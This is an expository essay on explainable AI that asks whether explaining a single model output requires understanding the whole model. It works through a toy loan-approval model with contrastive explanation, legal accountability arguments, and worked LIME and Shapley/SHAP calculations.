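# Whether explaining one model output requires understanding the whole model

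## The claim and the terms it uses

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field that seeks ways to show people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Such a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training on examples sets these numbers, and the trained function then turns each new input into an output. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write a model as f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ is the whole set of parameters. After training, θ stays fixed and only x changes from case to case.

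Some models have so few weights that a person can work out how they behave by reading them, but a large language model has billions, and even its developers cannot do this. People still want reasons for single outputs, and the usual example is a refused loan. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a refused applicant might want the reasoning in order to make a stronger application next time, or to contest a false premise and overturn the decision. The question is whether anyone must understand the whole model to tell an applicant why it refused her.

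A common claim is that explaining one model output requires identifying only the few factors that mattered in that case, not complete knowledge of the model's weights or of how its features depend on one another. TechTarget, a publisher of technology news and explainers, gives a popular version, saying that explainability "doesn't require observers to understand the model's inner workings" because it only offers insight into which features played into the outcome. The computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez and the lawyer Mason Kortz have argued for a more careful version in a legal setting. The trade association ITI (2022) borrowed a definition from an international standard that leans the same way. Under that definition, which doesn't mention the rest of the model, a system is explainable if it can express the "important factors" behind its results in a way humans can understand.

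Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what its terms mean, and a very small model is enough to define most of them.

### A loan model with eight possible applicants

The bank's model receives three yes/no facts about each applicant: whether income is adequate, whether the payment record is clean, and whether the applicant has been in work for a long time. It approves a loan only if income is adequate and at least one of the other two facts holds. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible kinds of applicant.

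| Adequate income | Clean payment record | Long employment | Output | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | |
| yes | yes | no | approve | |
| yes | no | yes | approve | |
| yes | no | no | refuse | Applicant A |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | |
| no | yes | no | refuse | |
| no | no | yes | refuse | |
| no | no | no | refuse | Applicant B |

The model grants loans to three of the eight possible kinds of applicant, which may not be three-eighths of real applicants. It refuses both Applicant A, who has adequate income but neither of the other two features, and Applicant B, who has none of the three.

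The weights behind such a table could be very simple. A model that gives two points for adequate income and one point for each of the other facts, and approves at three points or more, produces exactly the eight outputs above. So does a model with weights of 5, 2 and 2 and a cut-off of 7. Different weights can therefore produce the same behaviour, and somebody who knows the complete table still cannot tell which weights the bank uses.

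The three facts are the model's input features. An input feature is a quantity the model receives, which may differ from what the applicant typed into the form. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a draft specification from two international standards bodies, warns that several layers of processing can lie between the two. Applicant B presumably entered a salary, and an earlier step compared it with a threshold and passed "no" to the model. An explanation in terms of input features starts after that step. Researchers who study neural networks also use "feature" for a pattern of activity inside the network that represents something, such as a concept or a grammatical role. These are internal features, which the loan model is too small to need.

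The claim mentions features that "depend on one another", a phrase with two meanings that are easy to confuse. The first is an interaction in the model, which means that the effect of one input feature varies with the value of another. In the loan model, a clean payment record turns a refusal into an approval for an applicant with adequate income and a short employment history, but does not change the decision for an applicant without adequate income. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, give the formal test: a function has no interactions if and only if it can be written as a sum, g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …, in which each term uses a single feature. The points in the loan model add up this way, but the cut-off that turns the total into a yes or a no creates interactions.

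The other meaning concerns the data. People who have worked for a long time may be likelier to have an adequate income, in which case the bank can infer something about one from the other. This is statistical dependence, and it would exist among the bank's customers even if the bank had no model. König and his colleagues show both kinds in the prediction of house prices. Longitude and latitude have limited use alone, but together they identify a location, which is an interaction. Closeness to the ocean is useful by itself, but a model that already has longitude and latitude can do without it because the coordinates carry the same information, which is statistical dependence. The literature sometimes blurs the two terms. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) defines interactions as a "contextual dependence between features". It is safer to keep "interaction"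 for the model and "statistical dependence" for the data, since a person could fully understand either one without knowing anything about the other.

### One output or all of them

The table above is a global explanation of the loan model because it covers the model's behaviour over every input. A local explanation covers one output for one input, such as the refusal of Applicant A. In the ISO/IEC draft, the two differ in what they aim to explain, since a local explanation "does not try to explain the whole model".

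Some local explanations give each feature a number for its contribution to the output (an attribution score). Others list facts that were enough to determine the output (a sufficient reason) or facts whose change would have reversed it (a contrastive reason).

The local task may be easier because a complicated relationship can be nearly linear over a small range. In *Scope of Interpretability*, a section of his online textbook on the subject, Molnar uses the price of a flat as an example. Across all flats, price may rise with size along a complicated curve. But he says there is a chance that, if the size of one 100-square-metre flat varies by 10 square metres either way, the price follows a nearly straight line, which is easy to describe.

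Understanding "the whole model" could mean what Lipton calls simulatability, his strictest version of understanding a model. It requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. He notes that this could limit either the size of the model or the amount of calculation needed for one output. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a branching series of questions, may be very large while the path that any one case takes through it is short. In a balanced tree of 1,023 yes/no questions, for example, each applicant answers only ten. Almost anybody could follow one of these paths if somebody had found it for them, even though nobody could hold the whole tree in mind.

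### Interpretability and explainability

Many discussions base the claim on a contrast between interpretability and explainability, but sources define these terms too inconsistently to support it. TechTarget associates interpretability with a model's inner workings and explainability with the features that contributed to an outcome. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, nearly reverses these meanings. It defines explainability in terms of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, which answer "how", and interpretability in terms of the meaning of its output, which answers "why". Applicant A's question would be about explainability under TechTarget's definitions and interpretability under NIST's.

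Gambhir and colleagues define the terms differently again. They use "interpretability" for the ability to understand or approximate how a model works, and "explainability" for the further ability to connect that understanding with knowledge of the subject, in their case physics. A model must therefore be at least partly interpretable before anyone can explain it, and they state that explainable models that are not interpretable do not, in general, exist. TechTarget's sentence looks false under these definitions, but the conflict is smaller than it appears because Gambhir and colleagues require only "some degree" of interpretability and count probing a model from outside as a way to get it.

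Sources disagree about how interpretability relates to explainability. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some reverse the relation, and others use the words interchangeably. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) interviewed 15 people from industry and academia, 7 of whom took the two terms to be interchangeable. An argument that starts from "explainability, unlike interpretability, does not require…" therefore establishes very little until its author defines both terms. One can avoid both by asking what a local explanation requires, and of whom.

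### Three people who might need to know

TechTarget's sentence is about what "observers" must understand, and that word could refer to at least three parties. Applicant A receives the explanation, a person or program at the bank produces it, and someone else, perhaps an auditor or a court, may have to check it. Their needs could differ greatly, so the claim might be true for only some of them.

The knowledge a recipient needs from an answer depends on what she wants to do with it. She may need different facts to contest a mistake than to decide what to change before she applies again. In a 2021 report on the psychology of explanation, NIST concluded that a system's output should suit different types of users. More disclosure does not automatically help, since the bank could send Applicant A every weight in its model without improving her understanding. Zhong separates the analyst, who reads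 the evidence and selects an account of it, from the recipient, who then has to make sense of that account with her own background knowledge; one has to observe whether she succeeds. She may also mistake a short answer for a complete one. In its guidance, the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, tells organisations that use add-on tools to explain an opaque model to recognise that these tools will not give a full picture, and to make this limitation clear to the people who receive the decisions.

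For the explainer, the question is what information is needed to produce the explanation. Sometimes the explainer has only black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot see the weights. Carpentries Incubator's teaching material *Explainability methods overview* gives GPT-4 as an example of a model whose weights users cannot get, and adds that testing a model on chosen kinds of data can still reveal broad biases and trends. Other methods use the weights and the activity inside the network. TechTarget describes explainability as something people derive from observed patterns in outcomes, which covers black-box methods but leaves out these others.

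Having the weights is also different from understanding them, and the common phrase "black box" hides the difference. The ISO/IEC draft splits it in two. A closed box is a system from which one can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box is one that a person cannot understand from its own structure, whatever access that person has, and the draft remarks that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually an intelligible one. An open-weight language model, which anyone can download, is opaque without being closed. The loan model behind a web form would be closed, yet eight queries would fill in the entire table, and an outsider would then know everything about its behaviour without having seen a single weight. (The trick does not scale. Thirty yes/no features would take more than a billion queries.)

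People also can't understand a model one weight at a time. Molnar doubts that anyone can really picture even a linear model with five features, and he shows how a single weight can mislead. In a model that predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, the weight for rooms might be negative because, among houses of equal size, buyers may prefer fewer and larger rooms. Read without the weight for floor area, it would seem to mean that rooms make a house cheaper. A program that explains an output may read every weight and return a score even though no human understands more than a few of them. Evidence that an explanation requires the weights is therefore not evidence that it requires someone to understand them.

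The checker has to find out whether the explanation is faithful, that is, whether it correctly reports what produced the output. An explanation can be reasonable, polite and useful without being faithful. The ISO/IEC draft allows for this by defining an explanation as expressing either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it affected the process. Suppose Applicant A's letter cites her short time in employment. The bank may have taken that reason from the model, or an employee may have picked it from her file because it sounded like something banks care about. The letter would read the same either way, so she could not tell from it which had happened. To find out, the checker needs evidence from outside the letter, at minimum permission to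 run altered applications through the model and see the results.

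## Why a few factors can explain one outcome

Philosophers worked out most of the argument for the claim by thinking about events such as car crashes, and it carries over to machine learning with few changes. It runs like this:

1. A person who asks why something happened wants to know why it happened rather than something else.
2. Whatever made the difference between the two answers the question.
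3. Most of a model's detail makes no difference to whether it gives one particular output or the alternative.
4. So an explanation of that output may omit most of the detail.

The argument works well for Applicant A, who has adequate income but neither a clean payment record nor long employment. She asks why the model refused her rather than approving her. It would have approved her if she had had either a clean record or long employment, and that answers her question without mentioning the weights. The answer is the same whether the weights are 2, 1 and 1 or 5, 2 and 2, so she does not need to know which version the bank uses.

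### Refused rather than what?

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed social science research on how people explain things. One of his main findings was that people ask for explanations with a particular alternative in mind, which he calls a foil. For Applicant A, the foil is approval. *Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller wrote with colleagues, reports that most researchers in the field think every why-question has a foil, even if the speaker doesn't state it.

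The philosopher David Lewis disagrees in *Causal Explanation*. He distinguishes plain why-questions from contrastive ones and treats "rather than" as one way to indicate what sort of information one wants. This barely weakens the argument, since he also thinks that answers to both kinds of question are inevitably partial.

Changing the foil (the case used for comparison) can change the answer completely. Applicant A might ask why the bank refused her when it approved her neighbour, who differs from her only in having a clean payment record. The payment record is then the whole answer, and her employment is not part of it. Or she might ask why this bank refused her when another bank approved her. Suppose the other bank awards the same points but approves at two instead of three. The facts about her are the same at both banks, so only the cut-off, which is part of the model, can explain the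 difference. People who say that an explanation needs only "the factors that mattered" usually assume a foil in which a different applicant goes through the same model. That assumption suits loans but fits chatbots less well, because a paragraph of text has an enormous number of alternatives and someone who asks "why did it write that?" may not have one in mind.

Bas van Fraassen went further and included the questioner's interests in the explanation itself. On his account, a why-question consists of a topic, a set of alternatives, and a relation of relevance that determines what sort of fact can count as an answer, all of which depend on the context in which somebody asks. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, report Wesley Salmon's objection that purely pragmatic accounts of explanation cannot accommodate objective relevance. If context alone settled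 what was relevant, Applicant A's star sign could explain her refusal to anyone who believed in astrology. The argument for the claim needs only a modest part of the pragmatic view, which is that Applicant A may choose the foil. Once she has chosen it, facts about the model determine what made the difference.

### What the answer can leave out

Lewis says that any event has a causal history that is infinite or at least enormous. The causes of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car, and each of these has causes of its own. One person may blame the tyre, another the driver's drinking, and a third the driver's bad upbringing. All three can agree about the history and differ only over which part matters for their purposes. Lewis concludes that explaining an event means providing some information about its causal history. A complete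 explanation, containing the whole truth about that history, exists in principle, but he thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey it.

A foil helps us decide which causes to leave out of an explanation. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. He also liked places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains. This was one cause of his trip, but it would also have helped cause a trip to any of the other cities, so it cannot explain why he chose Melbourne over them.

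Most of a model's weights are like Lewis's fondness for trains, in that they contribute to the refusal of Applicant A and would also have contributed to her approval. The premise that the weights make no difference is therefore misleading and needs rewording. Suppose the bank cut the points for a clean record from one to a half. An applicant with adequate income, a clean record and short employment would then have two and a half points, which is below the cut-off of three, so a clean record would no longer have got Applicant A approved. The explanation can omit the weights because they are the same in the fact and the foil, but they still affect the outcome. To find out what would have happened with a clean record, the bank has to run the model again with all its weights.

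*Explainable AI* takes a related point from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*), who argued that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because it only requires understanding the difference between two cases. It is not always easier, because the explainer also has to know what would have happened in the case that did not occur. That can be hard to establish for a car crash but is usually easy for a computer program.

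Miller also found that people rarely, if ever, expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They select a few causes. This is good evidence about what audiences accept, but it doesn't show that they select the right causes, and Miller adds that cognitive biases influence the selection. If the bank told Applicant A only about her short employment, the explanation would be true, but she might spend years building up an employment history when a clean payment record would have been enough.

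### The legal version of the argument

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, reached much the same conclusion by asking what the law already demands of people. Their group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists found that US law varies a great deal in when it requires an explanation. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, for example, while nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. But the content of the explanations varies much less. When the law asks a person to explain a decision, it typically wants to know whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. They therefore propose that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions:

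- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

Doshi-Velez and her colleagues argue that explanation is distinct from transparency. They say an AI system's decision can be explained without knowing the "flow of bits" through the system, just as a person can explain a decision without anyone knowing the signals passing through their neurons.

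"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" reduces the legal requirement to two technical properties. Local explanation allows different decisions to have different reasons, so a bank may refuse one loan because of payment history and another because of low income. Counterfactual faithfulness means that the explanation should correctly predict what happens when the factors change. If the bank tells an applicant that her income determined the refusal and her income then rises, she can reasonably expect the loan. These predictions need to hold only for related cases. An explanation of how a frail, elderly patient was treated should still apply if the patient were somewhat less frail, but it need not apply to a young cancer patient.

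A model takes an input x and produces an output ŷ. A separate explanation system produces a rule e_x that people can understand, and applying this rule to x gives a prediction ỹ. The explanation is locally faithful if ỹ = ŷ for x and small changes to x. Anyone who can run both systems can measure how often ỹ and ŷ match and find the cases where they don't.

To find the factors, they propose changing the inputs systematically and watching the output. To test whether race played an improper role in a loan decision, for example, one submits the same application with only the race changed. If the output changes, race played a role. The company may want to know whether its data or its algorithm was at fault, but the law requires no further information, so the company can give the explanation without revealing the contents of its model.

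The comparison with neurons supports this less strongly than it may seem to. Courts manage without brain scans, but Doshi-Velez and her colleagues themselves note that people are notoriously inaccurate about why they made their decisions. A better reason for optimism is that models are reproducible. In a fraction of a second, a bank can change one fact in Applicant A's file and rerun its model, provided that it has kept the inputs. It can't run the same test on a loan officer, because he would remember the original file. Doshi-Velez and her colleagues stress that an AI system does not store its inputs automatically and that its designers must plan for this.

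Probing also relies on some assumptions. Doshi-Velez and her colleagues expect it to work partly because developers train models to have fairly simple decision boundaries, so that tiny changes in the input do not swing the output chaotically. That is an assumption about the model's general behaviour, and a local explanation depends on it whenever there are values between the probes. A bank that tests incomes of £30,000 and £31,000 learns about £30,500 only if nothing strange happens in between. The probes must also be possible to construct. To test whether a face-recognition system discriminates by gender, one needs a second face that is similar in every way except gender, and it isn't obvious what that face looks like. (A model can also reconstruct a protected attribute from other data, so deleting the attribute from the form doesn't settle the matter.)

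Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that the particular decision needs an explanation, rather than the system that makes it. But he argues that a list of factors helps only someone who already knows which factors are acceptable, and that a bank that knew this could write those factors into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. His first point seems right, but his objection seems too strong, since a bank may know that income is an acceptable factor and race isn't, yet not know how much income should count.

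### An applicant whom no single change would help

Applicant B has none of the three facts in her favour. The model still refuses her if the bank changes only her income, only her payment record, or only her employment. Someone who tested one factor at a time would find no effect, and might report that none of the three facts contributed to the refusal.

Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. Inadequate income is enough for a refusal, and so is the lack of both other facts. Applicant B is refused on both grounds, so removing either one would still leave the other. Overdetermination is an old problem for the simple test of causation, which says that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, decades of discussion have cast doubt on whether any simple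 analysis of this kind is adequate.

If changing one factor changes the output, the model used that factor, but an unchanged output for one applicant doesn't show that the model ignored it. Suppose a model refuses everyone with inadequate income and everyone of one particular race. An applicant in both groups asks whether her race counted against her. The bank changes only her race, the model still refuses her, and the bank reports that race made no difference. That is true in the narrow sense that her income was enough for a refusal, but the model still discriminates by race.

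Changing several facts at once can fix the problem with probing. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates a formal definition by Miller that allows this. A contrastive cause is a pair ⟨X = x, X = x′⟩ that explains another pair ⟨φ, ψ⟩, where φ is the fact and ψ the foil. Each half of the first pair can combine several conditions. For Applicant B, φ is refusal and ψ is approval, and the first pair might contrast inadequate income and an unclean record with adequate income and a clean one. A contrastive cause may mention only the parts of the complete causes that are relevant to both fact and foil. The definition applies relative to a causal model M and circumstances u, so confirming that an explanation of only two facts is correct may still require all of M, or the ability to run it.

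Another repair is to vary the background circumstances. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) summarises James Woodward's account of causation, on which X causes Y if a surgical change to X changes Y across a variety of circumstances. Applicant B's circumstances hide the effect of her income. If the bank gives her a clean payment record and then changes her income from inadequate to adequate or back, the output changes too.

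Either way, Applicant B gets a short answer. She needs adequate income together with one of the other two facts. A few factors still explain her refusal, but finding them can take more work than stating them. Three features give only three pairs to try, while 30 features give 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, and the explainer doesn't know in advance how large a set will be needed.

### Knowing what without knowing how

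A short explanation also has to be true. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, discusses someone who sees a barometer falling, knows that bad weather always follows, and predicts bad weather. The prediction is sound but doesn't explain the weather, because a barometer doesn't change it. Similarly, suppose nearly everyone the bank's model refuses rents their home, although the model never receives that fact. Renting would predict refusals very well without being the reason for any of them.

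Railton later described the complete account of an event as an ideal explanatory text. In his example, the radioactive decay of a single uranium nucleus, the text would first derive a law for the probability of decay from quantum physics. It would then state that this was a uranium-238 nucleus undisturbed by outside radiation, calculate its probability of decaying in the interval, and add in parentheses that it did decay. The equivalent for a loan refusal would include every weight, every step of the calculation and the training that produced the weights. Nobody has to write all this out, because a statement can explain by conveying part of the text. But the text must contain that part, and a plausible reason that an employee picks from Applicant A's file may not be in it.

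A true partial explanation can still include too little to be useful. Lewis recalls the doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". He points out that even this rules out some possibilities, such as that the opium is inert and a merchant secretly slips the patient a real sleeping drug. Similarly, Applicant A learns very little from "Your score was below our cut-off" beyond the fact that the bank didn't lose her form.

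For Railton, a good explanation does more than name true causes. If the forecaster adds that atmospheric pressure is falling, he has named a cause of the bad weather, but Railton thinks he will still "explain but poorly" until he can say how falling pressure makes the weather worse. By this standard, the answer to Applicant A is also a poor explanation, because it correctly identifies what would have changed the decision but leaves out how the model combines the facts. Even the full table of eight outputs would not satisfy Railton, who holds that understanding is a theoretical goal that goes beyond the ability to predict and control.

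How much the missing mechanism matters depends on who is asking. Applicant A can reapply with a clean payment record without knowing anything about points and cut-offs. But if her income fell in the meantime, the model would refuse her again, and she could not have predicted that from the answer. An engineer who wanted to know how the model treats other applicants would need either the mechanism or many more probes. Railton's objection is therefore serious for people who want to understand the model, but much less so for someone who wants to reverse one refusal.

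### Explanations that are partly false

Many methods for explaining outputs seem to break the rule that an explanation must be true. Fleisher's main example is LIME, a program that explains one output by building a simpler model. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs them through the original model, and fits this simpler model, which is linear, to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original input. It then reports the features with the largest weights in the linear model.

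Critics say that this produces rationalisations. The linear model computes a different function from the original and sometimes gives a different output, so the factors that explain its output may not explain the original's. Fleisher quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding". He accepts both differences but denies that they prevent real understanding, because scientists use false models all the time. The ideal gas law assumes that gas molecules don't affect one another. A biologist used a model that assumes an infinite population of asexually reproducing bats to explain why vampire bats share food. People still learn something about gases and bats from these deliberate falsehoods, which scientists call idealisations.

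Fleisher says that good idealisations have three benefits, and he finds all of them in LIME. First, they make a model simple enough to understand. Second, they show which details are unimportant by giving them an obviously false value, an idea he traces to philosophers including Michael Strevens. For example, the ideal gas law sets the interactions between molecules to zero because, in the right conditions, they hardly affect the pressure. Third, they leave out some real causes so that people can see the ones that interest them.

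The loan model shows how well this defence works, and where it stops working. Count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and fit a linear model by least squares to different sets of applications:

| Applications used | Weight for income | Weight for payment record | Weight for employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A and the three that differ from hers in one fact | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Applicant B and the three that differ from hers in one fact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
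| All eight | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The fit around Applicant A reproduces all four outputs exactly. It gives income a weight of zero, which is false of the loan model, since the model approves nobody without adequate income. But the zero is useful to an applicant who already has adequate income and wants to know what to change. The fit around Applicant B is also exact, because the model rejects all four applications, but it gives every factor a weight of zero, so an exact local fit doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Fitting all eight applications gives income a nonzero weight, but it also gives both applicants the same weights. LIME's own results would depend on how widely it samples and how quickly it discounts distant copies.

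Fleisher acknowledges that the range is narrow, and that a feature LIME treats as unimportant may matter a great deal if it changes by more than a small amount. He defends this because small changes are the ones people can usually make. He also assumes a competent reader. A physicist recognises the zero in the gas law as a simplification, but Applicant A has no reason to read a zero next to "income" on a bar chart that way. She may well conclude that the bank ignores income.

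Fleisher also admits that it is trivial to make a model that is simple and false. A simple model counts as an idealisation rather than a mistake if there is evidence that it succeeds, for instance by making accurate predictions, and he concedes that current methods often don't meet this standard. LIME and SHAP, a method that uses a scoring rule from game theory, can disagree about which features mattered most for the same output, and adversaries can fool some methods. Fleisher allows that successful uses may be fairly rare at present. His argument shows that an explanation can misrepresent a model and still help someone understand it, so critics can't reject a method merely because it simplifies, but it doesn't show that any particular letter from a bank is right. When the bank owes an applicant the reason for its decision, Fleisher says that the stated reason must be what actually drove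 the decision.

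## Scoring the influence of each input

A bank that changes an application to find out why it was refused has to choose which changes to try and how to combine the results. Attribution methods use fixed rules for both choices. They run the model on many altered inputs and convert the outputs into one score per feature. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, need only black-box access, so they are a good test of whether someone can explain an output without the model's weights.

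### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the program that Fleisher defends as a useful idealisation. LIME makes altered copies of the input by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image. It then fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on these copies, giving more weight to copies closer to the original input, and uses the simple model's coefficients as the scores.

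The explanation ξ(x) of the output for input x is the simple model that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ], where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the original model and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models, usually linear ones. Each z is an altered copy of x, z′ lists which parts of x it keeps, and π_x(z) weights z by its closeness to x. L measures how badly g imitates f near x. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, in practice by ruling out any g that uses more than a chosen number of features. The formula uses f's outputs but none of f's weights.

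Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier correctly classified 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. This is quite good evidence that explaining one output doesn't require understanding the whole model, since explaining single outputs exposed a serious fault without anyone examining the model's weights.

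The weakness of LIME is that someone has to decide what counts as close. Suppose the bank fits a linear model to all eight kinds of applicant, and cuts an applicant's weight by a fixed factor for every fact in which she differs from Applicant A, who has adequate income but neither a clean payment record nor long employment. The scores then depend on the factor:

| Weight kept for each difference | Income | Payment record | Employment |
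|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One half | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Income is the least important feature in the first row and the most important in the second, although the model and the applicant are the same. The bank can't determine from the loan model which row to use. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) notes that the choice is especially hard when there are many features, and that LIME can give different scores on different runs because it generates the copies at random. According to the textbook chapter *Explainability*, SHAP has largely replaced LIME as a more stable alternative.

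### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on it by treating the features as players. The payoff is the difference between the model's output for this input and a baseline, usually its average output. The score of feature i is

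φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

F is the set of all features, and S runs through every set that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary. Choosing how the others should vary is difficult when features are statistically dependent, but the three features here are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. The second bracket is the change in the average output when feature i also takes the applicant's value.

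The first bracket counts orderings. An applicant's facts can be fixed one at a time, in any order. The effect of fixing her income may depend on which facts are already fixed, so the Shapley value averages this effect over every possible order. Three facts can be fixed in six orders.

With approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the average output of the loan model is 3/8. This is the full calculation of the income score for Applicant A:

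| Facts fixed before income | Average output before | Average output after | Change | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/8 | 3/4 | +3/8 | 2 |
| Payment record | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 | 1 |
| Employment | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The score is (2 × 3/8 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 2 × 0) ÷ 6 = 5/24. The same method gives the other scores, including those of Applicant B, who has none of the three facts in her favour:

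| | Income | Payment record | Employment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 | −9/24 |
| Applicant B | −5/24 | −2/24 | −2/24 | −9/24 |

Both totals equal −3/8, which is the output for a refusal (0) minus the average output (3/8). Applicant A's income has a positive score because it counted in her favour, even though the model refused her.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of additive scores has three desirable properties: the scores and the baseline add up to the output; a feature missing from the input gets zero; and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This gives SHAP a firmer foundation than LIME, whose settings are a matter of judgement. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the scores are unique only once v is fixed, and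 that the proof does not determine v.

The scores depend partly on the choice of baseline. *The Explanation Game* (2019) reports that people typically use the model's average output or its output for a particular reference input, such as an empty string for a model that judges the sentiment of a text. The baseline serves the same purpose as the foil in a why-question. If the bank compares Applicant A with her neighbour, who differs from her only in having a clean payment record, her payment record scores −1 and the other facts score 0. If it compares her with somebody who has all three facts, her payment record and her employment score −1/2 each. If it compares her with Applicant B, whom the model also refused, every score is 0. All of these scores are correct Shapley values for the same refusal.

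With an average baseline, an applicant's scores also depend on the bank's other applicants. Suppose that 90% of applicants had adequate income instead of half. Applicant A's income score would fall from 5/24 to 1/24, because adequate income would no longer distinguish her much from the average applicant, even though the model would process her application exactly as before.

### What goes into a score

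The two versions of the loan model, with weights of 2, 1 and 1 or 5, 2 and 2, have identical SHAP scores because they produce identical outputs. To that extent, the claim that an explanation doesn't need the weights is right. But the average of 3/8 in the first row of the calculation is taken over the model's outputs for all eight possible applicants, so the bank used the model's complete behaviour to explain one refusal.

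This is impossible for larger models, so SHAP estimates the scores from a sample. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates them with a weighted regression much like LIME's, but with different weights. If an application contains 30 facts, an altered version that keeps only one of them gets as much weight as one that keeps 29. SHAP is local in that it explains one applicant's output, but it also queries the model on applications very different from hers.

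Amoukou and Brunel show what can go wrong as a result. Their example is a model that switches between two formulas:

f(X) = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ if X₆ ≤ 0, and f(X) = a₃X₃ + a₄X₄ if X₆ > 0.

A bank might similarly use one formula for existing customers and another for new ones. The output for an existing customer would depend only on X₁ and X₂, yet SHAP can also give her nonzero scores for X₃ and X₄, because some of the queries change her status to new customer. The effect grows with the share of new customers in the population. It occurs even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact, so better data or more computing power would not remove it. LIME has also been found to have trouble identifying the locally important features of this model.

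Whether this is an error depends on the question being asked. X₃ and X₄ help explain how the customer's output compares with the average over everybody, but they weren't used to calculate her output, and she would probably take the scores to mean that they were. Amoukou and Brunel propose dividing the inputs into regions where features matter in similar ways, and then scoring the features within a region. Finding the regions requires data with known outcomes and new models, each trained without one of the features. A more local explanation thus requires more knowledge of the overall pattern, although a computer can do all this work without anyone understanding the original model.

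### The most influential factor may not be decisive

Of Applicant B's three features, income has the largest negative score, at −5/24, compared with −2/24 for each of the others. She could reasonably conclude that she should raise her income. If she did only that, she would have the same features as Applicant A, whom the model also refuses.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that such mistakes are likely because scores measure influence on a model's prediction, while people want to know what would change the decision. In one example, a system computes A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ from three yes/no features and accepts anyone who gets at least 1. Somebody with all three features gets 22. Compared with a baseline of zero, A₃ has the largest Shapley value, 10 against 6 for each of the others. But A₃ can never affect the decision,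 because anyone with A₁ or A₂ already has enough points and A₃ adds nothing without at least one of them.

Scoring the yes/no decision instead of the points solves that problem, since A₃ then gets zero. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct another system in which a feature scores zero even though removing it would reverse the decision. Adding the feature changes the decision from no to yes in two of the six orders and from yes to no in two others, so the effects cancel.

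Fernández-Loría and colleagues found similar problems with real loan data. They trained a model on records from Lending Club, an online lender, and simulated a system that refused anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 23%. SHAP ranked the size of the loan first for all four refusals they examined. One of these applicants had six different sets of changes that would have reversed the refusal, none containing an unnecessary change. Another had 15, and the two applicants had only one set in common. When the researchers restricted the second applicant's explanation to loan size and income, each scored 0.5, and changing either was enough to reverse the refusal. With a cut-off 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have to change both, but the scores stayed the same.

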